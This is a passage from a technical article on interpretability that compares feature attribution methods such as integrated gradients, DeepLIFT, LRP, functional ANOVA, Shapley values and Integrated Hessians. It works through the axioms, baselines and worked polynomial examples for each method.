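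Integrated gradients can also give nearby inputs very different attributions. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, x₁ gets all the credit at (1, 1.01) and x₂ gets all of it at (1.01, 1). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proved that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLU or max units, but not in models whose gradient changes at a limited rate. If no partial derivative exceeds M in magnitude and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, each attribution changes by at most M + rL/2 per unit of distance, where r is the feature's range.

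We also cannot tell from the identical attributions for f and g that only f contains an interaction. Butler and colleagues can distinguish such cases by applying the attribution formula twice.

### The axioms and the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because, in every experiment they could think of, they could not tell whether a poor result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method. Besides Sensitivity(a), implementation invariance and completeness, they state three requirements. Sensitivity(b), also known as the dummy axiom, requires zero attribution for any feature on which the function does not depend. Linearity requires the attributions of a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions. Symmetry preservation requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the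 output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

Integrating the gradient along any path from the baseline to the input, not just the straight line, gives complete attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call all such methods path methods. They claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients are the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also satisfy all the axioms.

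Both claims needed correction. The first rests on a theorem from economics about sharing a project's cost among its users, where costs never fall when someone demands more and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that the theorem does not apply. Their counterexample uses a path that doubles back. For example, with the function x₁x₂, the path could go once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Summing the changes along each edge gives −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, even though raising x₁ never lowers the output. This method satisfies all four axioms, but an average over paths that only move forward could not give x₁ a negative number for this function.

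Lundstrom and colleagues correct the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature receive a negative attribution if the output never falls along any forward path from baseline to input. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) are exactly the weighted averages of attributions along forward paths. Integrated gradients use one such path, and Shapley values average over the paths that switch one feature at a time.

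Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second claim in 2021. The symmetry requirement covers only features that share both their input value and their baseline value, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* closes the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when the user converts a feature, its baseline and the model to another scale, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. One can then rescale any problem so that every feature that differs from its baseline runs from 0 to 1. Symmetry then applies to all of these features, so the path must be straight.

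The same paper derives integrated gradients from three other sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey object that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Their objection is fair for the proof from symmetry, which considers only single forward-moving paths, but two of the others start from all methods that use a baseline. Each of those two needs an additional axiom that not everyone would accept. One is proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's attribution from a zero baseline is proportional to its value. The paper itself says that this makes more sense for investments than for machine learning, and that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

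Another of the proofs starts from products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and a zero baseline, integrated gradients give x₁ 100/101 of the output because it appears 100 times in the product, while Shapley values give each feature half. The paper describes the first division as equitable and the second as naive. But if both features are always 0 or 1, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and x₁x₂ return the same output on all data. At (1, 1), integrated gradients are about (0.99, 0.01) for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and (0.5, 0.5) for x₁x₂. The agreement between f and g therefore depended on x₂ and x₃ appearing equally often in the product in f.

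### Choosing the baseline

Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ, a feature at its baseline value always receives zero attribution. With a black baseline, black pixels receive zero even if they belong to a blackbird, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. With a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, pixels in smooth areas such as sky barely differ from their baseline values, so most of the attribution goes to edges and texture. With a baseline of average feature values, age receives zero attribution for a patient of average age, however much the model relies on it.

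Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. A low score is not enough, because a tiny, deliberate change to a photograph of a microscope can make it score zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect it. For text they use a vector of zeros. It corresponds to no word, but they report that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

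The input-shift test that Kindermans and colleagues introduced in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* shows that a zero baseline can mean something different after the inputs are shifted. Suppose a model returns 0.1 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 degrees the output is 2, and a zero baseline attributes all of it to the temperature. The equivalent model for kelvins returns 0.1(x − 273.15), which is also 2 at 293.15, but a zero baseline now gives an attribution of 29.3 because it represents absolute zero instead of the freezing point of water. If the user converts the baseline to 273.15 as well, the attribution is 2 again. Integrated gradients fail the test with a fixed zero baseline and pass it when the baseline shifts with the data, as affine scale invariance requires.

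The baseline can also determine whether two equally good models appear to agree. Suppose x₁ is a separate switch and every switch is on half the time, so the average input is (½, ½, ½). There, f returns 1 and g returns 1.5. No switch is ever half on, so we can't use the data to choose between these values, but integrated gradients measured from the average input depend on which value the model returns there.

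Erion and colleagues' expected gradients method averages integrated gradients over many baselines from the training data. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, the motivation was that synthetic baselines, such as black or white images, lie outside the data distribution. The attributions then sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. In the example, each wired switch gets 1 unit in f and g from the half of the baselines where the wired switches are off, and nothing from the half where they are already on.

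| Model | Plain gradient at (1, 1, 1) | Integrated gradients from zero | Integrated gradients from the average | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (½, ¾, ¾) | (½, ½, ½) |
| g | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (½, ½, ½) | (½, ½, ½) |
| h | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (½, 1, 0) | (½, 1, 0) |

With expected gradients, f and g get the same attributions again. For any two models that agree on the data, the attributions must add up to the same total, because every baseline is a real input. The division among the features can still differ, as it does for h.

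### Leaving the straight line

Even if the baseline is realistic, the points between it and the input may not be. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, and a switch is never halfway between "off" and "on". Training does not directly test the model at such points, yet the model's gradients there determine the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about Shapley values, which mix features of the input with features of the baseline, but it also applies to the straight line from baseline to input. If the baseline is black, the points in between are darkened copies of the photograph, which are probably less unusual inputs for an image classifier than double exposures.

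Researchers have proposed many other paths. All of them keep completeness, because the fundamental theorem applies to any path with the same endpoints. Guided integrated gradients avoids regions with steep slopes, and blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred image and sharpens it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) follows an approximate geodesic, the shortest path under a measure of distance that depends on the model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a singular value decomposition of the difference between input and baseline to add broad structure before fine detail.

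The guided and geodesic paths depend on the model, so two models can differ both in their gradients and in where the method measures them. The spectral path depends only on the input and the baseline, so it is the same for every model. Model-dependent paths may also lose symmetry. The geodesic paper accepts that only the straight line preserves symmetry for every function, but argues that the geodesic path preserves it for the particular network being explained.

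*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) builds its path from a graph of how the features influence one another, which the user must supply. It keeps most of the axioms, some only under conditions on the graph, but gives up one, apparently Sensitivity(b). That would make sense, since a feature the model doesn't use could still receive credit for influencing features it does use.

The entropy-regularised version by Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keeps the straight line in its experiments but divides each step differently. Ordinary integrated gradients divide the change in output over a small step in proportion to each feature's slope times the distance it moves. The new method gives feature i the share

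wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the partial derivative at that step. These are the most even shares, in the sense of maximum entropy, for which the weighted average of the squared slopes stays above a set level. A larger τ makes them more even. They always sum to 1, so completeness holds.

Myana and colleagues tested eleven image classifiers and found that τ = 3 worked well for several of them. The maps matched the outlines of objects about 24% better than those from the next-best method and were about 47 times more stable under small random changes to the input. The two methods scored about the same on faithfulness tests, with the maps from Myana and colleagues 0.44% better on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 0.40% worse on a set of pet photographs.

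The size of the stability gain depends on the measure. For the six ImageNet classifiers, the lead over the next-best method was a factor of 31 to 200 when measured by the largest absolute change in the map, but only 1.4 to 13 when measured by relative changes. Some stability is also gained by losing information, because a map that gave every pixel the same share would barely change. The shares are never zero, so a feature the model ignores still receives credit, which violates Sensitivity(b). For h with τ = 3, the formula gives (0.68, 1.84, 0.48), so x₃ receives 0.48 although h does not use it. Myana and colleagues caution that low noise and high stability do not guarantee faithfulness.

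### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) need only one backward pass through the network instead of dozens or hundreds, but they can break implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

p(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

q(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside their outer ReLUs are equal, and if x₁ is less than 1, both networks return 0. The output is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

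DeepLIFT's basic rule replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. In p, both inner ReLUs have a ratio of 1. The input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its ratio is ½. So x₁ receives 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5, and x₂ receives 1 × (−1) × ½ = −0.5. In q, the input to the first inner ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its ratio is ⅔. The outer ReLU has a ratio of 1. So x₁ receives 3 × ⅔ = 2, and x₂ receives −1. Integrated gradients are (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, because both have a gradient of (0, 0) on the first half of the path and (1, −1) on the second.

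Along a single chain of units, these ratios multiply correctly because the intermediate changes cancel. The chain rule fails for them when several features feed into one unit, because that unit's ratio then depends on the combined change in those features.

LRP starts from the output and divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The outer unit of p receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −1 from the constant. If the constant gets no share, x₁ receives 3/(3 − 1) = 1.5 and x₂ receives −0.5. The same rule gives 2 and −1 for q. If the constants keep their shares, both networks give (3, −1), which equals gradient times input but sums to 2 instead of 1.

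Guided backpropagation, a related method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, always assigns x₂ an attribution of zero in p, even where raising x₂ lowers the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues warn that training could produce either of two equivalent sets of weights, so DeepLIFT or LRP could give different attributions for the same function.

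## Functional ANOVA and Shapley values

Another way to measure contributions is to remove features and see how the output changes. This requires running the model, not differentiating it, so it also works for decision trees. Their output changes in steps, which makes their gradient zero almost everywhere. Two models that compute the same function get the same attributions, as long as the user removes features the same way for both.

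### What it means to remove a feature

Few models accept inputs with missing features, so removed features must be replaced with other values. If S is the set of features that keep their actual values, the value of S, written v(S), is the model's output when all the other features are replaced. With a baseline, the replacements are the baseline values. For f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, v is 0 if no feature keeps its value, 1 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone, 2 for x₂ and x₃ together, and 3 for all three.

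When the removed features are drawn from a reference distribution, v(S) is the average output over many random draws. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that this avoids choosing a single baseline, such as all zeros, whose meaning can be arbitrary.

### Building the functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA uses these values to split the output into a constant, main effects and interactions. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent fair bits, so each is 0 or 1 with probability ½ whatever the others are. (The switches x₂ and x₃ are no longer wired together.) The average output is ½ + 2 × ¼ = 1, which is the constant. If we fix x₁ at 1 and average over the other two features, the output is 1.5. Subtracting the constant leaves 0.5, the main effect of x₁ at this input. For a pair of features, we fix both, average over the third, and subtract the constant and both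 main effects. In general,

f_S(x) = v(S) − (the sum of f_T(x) over all smaller sets T contained in S)

At (1, 1, 1), the calculation goes as follows.

| Features kept | Average output v(S) | Sum of lower-order parts | New part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
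| all three | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The new parts add up to the output of 3, and the only interaction is between x₂ and x₃.

Hoeffding introduced the functional ANOVA decomposition in 1948, and Sobol' used it in 1993 to measure how much each input affects a model's output (*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance*, 2024). Hooker applied it to black-box models in 2004.

ANOVA stands for analysis of variance. If the features are independent, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. For f with fair bits, the total variance is 1, and the three main effects and the interaction contribute ¼ each. A feature's total Sobol' index is the share of the variance from all parts that involve it, which is ¼ for x₁ and ½ for each of x₂ and x₃. These indices sum to 1.25 because the interaction is counted for both x₂ and x₃, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity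 analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) points out. If the features are correlated, the variances of the parts no longer add up to the variance of the output.

Main effects alone can be misleading about a feature's importance. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) decomposed the variance of a model trained on California housing data. Median income had almost no main effect but a strong influence through interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude.

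### The same model with different inputs

Sivill and Flach assume in their example that the inputs are independent with a mean of zero. For instance, each feature might be −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average output of f is then 0. Fixing x₂ at 1 and averaging over x₃ gives 2 × 1 × 0 = 0, so x₂ has no main effect, and neither does x₃. The main effect of x₁ is 1, and the interaction between x₂ and x₃ is 2. The model and the input are the same as before, but the interaction rose from 0.5 to 2, and the main effects of x₂ and x₃ fell from 0.5 each to zero.

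A functional ANOVA therefore depends on both the model and a reference distribution. The gradient doesn't depend on the distribution. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the partial derivative with respect to a feature is the sum of the derivatives of all the parts that involve it. For x₂, the main effect and the interaction each contribute a slope of 1 with fair bits. With mean-zero inputs, the main effect contributes 0 and the interaction contributes 2. The total slope is 2 in both cases, but the slopes of the parts are not their sizes.

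### The Shapley value

Functional ANOVA can produce up to 2^d parts for d features. The Shapley value reduces them to one number per feature. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Here, the features are the participants and v(S) is what the group S can earn. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

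where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For x₂ in f with a zero baseline, the marginal contribution is 0 without x₃ and 2 with it, and these average to 1 as before.

Four axioms determine this formula. Completeness (which game theorists call efficiency), the dummy axiom and linearity are the same as for integrated gradients, except that they apply to the value function v instead of the model. The fourth, symmetry, requires two features to receive the same amount if they make the same marginal contribution to every set of features that contains neither.

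*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives a short proof. It starts with a value function that equals 1 if every member of a group R is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom assigns zero to features outside R. Symmetry assigns equal amounts to the members of R, and completeness requires these to sum to 1, so each member receives 1/|R|. Apart from a constant, every value function is a weighted sum of such functions, so linearity determines the attributions for all other value functions.

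Fumagalli and colleagues show that the weights in that sum are exactly the parts of the functional ANOVA. The Shapley value therefore gives each feature its whole main effect and splits each interaction equally among the features involved. x₂ receives 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75 with fair bits and 0 + 2/2 = 1 with mean-zero inputs.

Different axioms lead to different rules, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every set S the same weight but does not satisfy completeness. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓ but a Banzhaf value of ¼, so the Banzhaf values leave a quarter of the output unassigned.

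### Comparing models that fit the same data

The models g = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and h = x₁ + 2x₂ agree with f whenever the switches x₂ and x₃ match. Their Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are as follows.

| Model | Plain gradient | Shapley values, zero baseline | Shapley values, independent fair bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (½, ¾, ¾) |
| g | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (½, ½, ½) |
| h | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (½, 1, 0) |

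With a zero baseline, f and g have different gradients but the same Shapley values. With independent bits, their Shapley values differ because the averages now include inputs with only one switch on, where f and g return different outputs. The Shapley values of h differ from those of both f and g in either case.

These numbers match the integrated gradients from a zero baseline and from the average input. The two methods agree for any sum of products in which no feature appears twice in the same product. They differ for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, because the Shapley formula never uses the values between a feature's stand-in and its actual value.

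This also makes Shapley values less sensitive to small differences between models. If v(S) differs by at most ε between two models for every S, each marginal contribution differs by at most 2ε, and so does their average, the Shapley value. Adding the wave 0.001 sin(10,000(x₂ − x₃)) to f changes the integrated gradients from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 11, −9), but changes each Shapley value by at most 0.002. This bound holds however sharply the models curve, but it requires the models' outputs to be close on mixed inputs such as (1, 1, 0), where f returns 1 and h returns 3. A good score on the data does not ensure that.

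### What the uniqueness proof leaves open

The axioms determine how to divide v, but not which v to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists methods that retrain the model without the removed features, substitute a baseline, draw from a distribution, or average over cases that share the remaining features' values. All apply the Shapley formula, but their results can differ greatly. The uniqueness result still rules out other ways of dividing a given v, so Sundararajan and Najmi go a little too far in concluding that these differences make it meaningless. But it doesn't determine whether x₂ should get 1 or ¾ in the table above.

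They also point out that the axioms apply to v rather than to the model, which is what users care about. A feature the model doesn't use can still affect v if removing it changes the values substituted for other features, as can happen when features are correlated. They prefer a version that uses a single baseline, and they prove that it is the only method satisfying a set of axioms about the model itself.

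### Consistency

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularised Shapley values in machine learning under the name SHAP. One of its requirements is consistency, in a narrow sense. If a feature's marginal contribution to every set of other features is at least as large in one model as in another, its attribution in the first model must be at least as large too.

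Several popular scores for decision trees violate this requirement. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show this with two small models of disease risk. Model A returns 80 if a patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 to that output whenever the patient has a cough, so cough matters more in model B. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20 in model A and 25 in model B.

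The Saabas method follows a patient's path down the tree and credits each split with the change in average output. Model A splits on fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms, the average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split. Model B splits on cough first, so for the same patient, the average rises from 25 to 50 at the cough split and from 50 to 90 at the fever split.

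| Method | Model A: fever, cough | Model B: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| Shapley | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |

The Saabas score for cough falls from 40 to 25 even though the model relies more on cough. Gain, a common measure that adds up the reduction in error at a feature's splits, fails in the same way, falling from 800 to 625 for cough when the error is mean squared error. Lundberg and colleagues also showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. This suggests that people find the Shapley division of a simple interaction natural, though the study tested only one tree.

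Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, shows with a counterexample that symmetry does not follow from consistency, completeness and missingness, the requirement that features absent from the input get zero. Lundberg and Lee had considered symmetry redundant and claimed that only Shapley values satisfy the other three requirements. One simple counterexample is to switch on the features in the same fixed order for every model and credit each with the change it produces. This method meets all three requirements, but for f it gives (1, 0, 2), so x₂ and x₃ receive different amounts even though their roles are identical.

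Saabas scores violate consistency because their feature order depends on the tree, and in the same example it changed between models A and B. A single order is consistent if it is the same for every model. This contradicts a common explanation, given in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), that Saabas scores must violate consistency because they do not average over all orders.

Consistency compares marginal contributions, not accuracy, so models that predict equally well can have different attributions. The marginal contribution of x₂ is always 2 in h, but either 0 or 2 in f, so consistency requires only that x₂ receive at least as much in h as in f. Its Shapley values, 2 in h and 1 in f, satisfy this. In g, the marginal contribution of x₂ is always 1, which is sometimes more and sometimes less than in f, so consistency doesn't constrain how its attributions in f and g compare. Its Shapley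 values in f and g are equal because 0 and 2 happen to average to 1.

### A few choices behind most methods

Many other attribution methods also remove features, including methods that were not derived from game theory. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) describes such methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) places 26 existing methods in this scheme. Occlusion, for example, explains a single output by replacing a feature of the complete input with a baseline and measuring how much the output drops. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values across the dataset and measures the increase in the model's error.

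Gevaert and Saeys formalized these choices. They proved that every valid way of splitting a function into additive parts corresponds to some way of removing features. They also proved that each removal-based method amounts to a weighted sum of the values of a cooperative game, so researchers can derive a method's properties from its decomposition and weights instead of testing each method separately.

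Fumagalli and colleagues ask users to make four choices. The first is whether to explain one prediction or the model's overall behaviour, and the second is whether to measure single features, groups or interactions. The third is whether to replace removed features with baseline values, independent draws or draws that depend on the remaining features. The fourth is how much of the higher-order interactions to include, and for single features it has three options. The pure effect adds the feature to an otherwise empty input and includes no interactions. The full effect removes the feature from the complete input and includes every interaction it belongs to. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features involved.

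For f with a zero baseline, the pure effects are (1, 0, 0), the Shapley values are (1, 1, 1) and the full effects are (1, 2, 2). The full effects equal gradient times input because f is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed. For g and h, which have no interactions, all three measures agree. Comparing pure and full effects can therefore distinguish f from g, which have the same Shapley values with a zero baseline.

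The choice can even change the sign, so two analysts could report opposite signs for the same word and both be correct. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect but a positive Shapley value and full effect. On its own, it made the prediction more negative, while in context it helped reverse the effect of "bad".

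Fumagalli and colleagues say that their framework only partly covers some gradient-based methods and LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs near the input. Sarpong and Commey use a broader list of choices, including the path for integrated gradients and the rule by which methods such as LRP pass scores backwards through a network. Such schemes help explain why two methods disagree, but the user still has to decide which question to ask.

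### Exact computation and sampling

Calculating Shapley values exactly from the Shapley formula requires v(S) for all 2^d sets, which is over a billion sets with 30 features. Computing each v(S) takes one run of the model with a single baseline and many runs with a reference distribution. Pure and full effects take much less computation, since each requires only two values of v per feature.

For decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues developed a faster method called Tree SHAP. It passes through each tree once, tracking what proportion of the feature sets of each size would reach each leaf. The running time grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with each added feature. They report that explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features takes 0.08 seconds.

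The fast algorithm uses a particular choice of v. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples in each. Sundararajan and Najmi report Lundberg's clarification that the implied reference distribution is the one "generated by the tree". If features are correlated, they can therefore receive different attributions in two trees that compute the same function but split in a different order, even though the calculation is exact.

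For other models, people usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. One method draws random feature orders and averages the marginal contributions. For f with a zero baseline, x₂ receives 0 or 2 in each order, so the estimate from n orders has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 orders. For g and h, every order gives the same answer. Sampling error comes from interactions, so estimates can be much less reliable for one model than for another with the same exact Shapley values. Pairing each order with its reverse removes the error for f, because x₂ comes before x₃ in exactly one order of each pair.

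Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses linear regression instead. It fits one coefficient per feature to the values of many sets, and gives a set of size s the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and complete sets, which forces the coefficients to satisfy completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression includes every set. They also found that, with sampled sets, it needs fewer runs of the model than sampling orders does for similar accuracy.

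*Shapley Values* (2025) notes that, for a value function without interactions, the sampled regression is exact once the sampled sets determine the coefficients. Suppose we sample only the sets {x₁} and {x₂}. For g, this correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For f, it gives (1, 0, 2), while sampling {x₁} and {x₃} gives (1, 2, 0), which happens to be the exact answer for h. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes never drawing the same set twice. The sampling error then falls to zero once every set has been drawn, and standard methods for finite populations can estimate it before then.

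A second source of noise is the sample of background inputs used to estimate v. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measured how often noise in Kernel SHAP made the ranking of two features unstable. With 50 background inputs, 47 of 435 pairs (11%) were unstable. With 200, this fell to 4% but took four times as much computation. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable. More sampling can make the rankings for a single network more stable, but it doesn't remove the differences between networks.

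## Separating feature combinations from single features

With a baseline of zero, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give attributions of (1, 1, 1) at the input (1, 1, 1) for f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ and for g = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while the other features stay at 0 adds 1 to g but doesn't change f, and this difference can't be recovered from the attributions.

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) give a more extreme example. Their network has a high output if exactly one of two features is on, and a low output otherwise. With both features on, integrated gradients from a zero baseline give the same attributions as with both off. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ behaves the same way. Each feature adds 1 on its own, and the interaction subtracts 2. Splitting the interaction equally leaves each feature with 1 − 1 = 0, as if neither had any effect.

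### How methods share out an interaction

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, trace many of the differences between methods to how they divide interactions. They write the model as a Taylor series around the baseline, which is a sum of products of powers of the features' changes from it, and sort the terms by the features they contain:

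f(x) = f(b) + Σᵢ ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

The independent effect ψ(i) collects all terms that contain only feature i. The interaction effect J(S) collects all terms that contain every feature in the set S and no others. With a zero baseline, f is already split into these effects, with ψ(1) = 1 and J({2, 3}) = 2.

Deng and colleagues proved that J(S) can also be computed without derivatives, from the model's outputs with some features set to the baseline. For two features, J is the output with both present, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the baseline output. For x₂ and x₃ in f, that is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that these effects are the parts of a functional ANOVA that uses a single baseline.

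An attribution is then a weighted sum of the independent and interaction effects, with weights that depend on the method. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its features. Integrated gradients splits each term in proportion to its features' exponents, and occlusion assigns the whole interaction to every feature in it. The table shows the shares of the term x₁²x₂x₃², an example from Deng and colleagues, with a zero baseline.

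| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The last row follows from the rule for differentiating powers. Multiplying the derivative of xᵢᵏ by xᵢ gives k times xᵢᵏ, so gradient times input gives each feature the whole term multiplied by that feature's exponent. Integrated gradients divides these amounts by the sum of the exponents in the term. For f, this changes (1, 2, 2) to (1, 1, 1).

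Deng and colleagues instead describe gradient times input as a method that keeps only first-order terms. They expand the model around the input in their proof for this method, but around the baseline in the rest of their framework. The first-order terms of f are (1, 2, 2) at the input but (1, 0, 0) at the zero baseline. Gradient times input is therefore a first-order approximation that already includes the interaction between x₂ and x₃, and counts it twice.

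Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should cover nearly all the terms, give no part of a term to features outside it, and share out each term exactly once. Integrated gradients, expected gradients, Shapley values and three backpropagation methods meet all three criteria. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation fail the second because they can give a feature credit for an interaction among other features, and occlusion fails the third.

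Methods that pass all three tests must agree on any model without interactions, because each feature then receives exactly ψ(i). With the same baseline, they can disagree only about how to share interactions. This explains why Shapley values and integrated gradients disagree over min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Either feature alone leaves the output at zero, so the whole output of 1 is an interaction. (This function has a kink and therefore no Taylor series at zero, but the formula based on outputs still works.)

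The tests don't determine which split is right. Deng and colleagues suggest that Shapley values may suit images better, because integrated gradients favour pixels with large values. Their formula doesn't support this reason, since the shares depend on the exponents, not the pixel values. For example, for x₁x₂ at (1, 3), both methods give each feature 1.5.

They also checked their formulas, with only first- and second-order terms, on a small network that classified handwritten digits. The average error was at most 2.7%. However, each baseline was the input plus random noise. A black image could be much further from the input, and higher-order terms would then matter more.

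### Giving pairs their own numbers

Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, apply integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives the attribution of feature i, which is itself a function of the input. The second pass divides that attribution among all the features. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(b + st(x − b)) ds dt

The second derivative of f with respect to x₂ and x₃ is 2 everywhere, and the double integral of st is ¼, so Γ₂₃ = Γ₃₂ = 0.5. The self-effect Γ₂₂ is the integrated gradient of x₂ minus x₂'s interactions with other features, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The self-effect of x₃ is also 0.5, and that of x₁ is 1. The entries sum to 3.

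The Shapley-Taylor index divides the same total differently. For single features, the second-order version records the change in output when that feature alone leaves the baseline. For pairs, it uses the second difference

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

where v is the value of a set of features, as for Shapley values. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines the pair's score as the average of this difference over random orders of the features, with T as the set of features that come before both i and j. Gevaert and Saeys give an equivalent formula,

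(2/d) Σ_T Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(d − 1, |T|)

where the sum runs over all sets T that exclude i and j, and C counts sets as in Kernel SHAP. For x₂ and x₃ in f, T is either empty or {x₁}, and Δ is 2 in both cases. The score is therefore (2/3)(2/1 + 2/2) = 2. Neither x₂ nor x₃ changes the output alone, so both get 0, and x₁ gets 1. The total is again 3.

Both methods satisfy completeness, but the Integrated Hessians make x₂ appear to have an effect of its own, while the Shapley-Taylor scores indicate that it has none without x₃. With a zero baseline, the Shapley-Taylor description is correct. Janizek and colleagues call Γ₂₂ a main effect, but it comes from a pure interaction. The first pass gives x₂ the attribution x₂x₃, and the second pass splits this product equally between x₂ and x₃.

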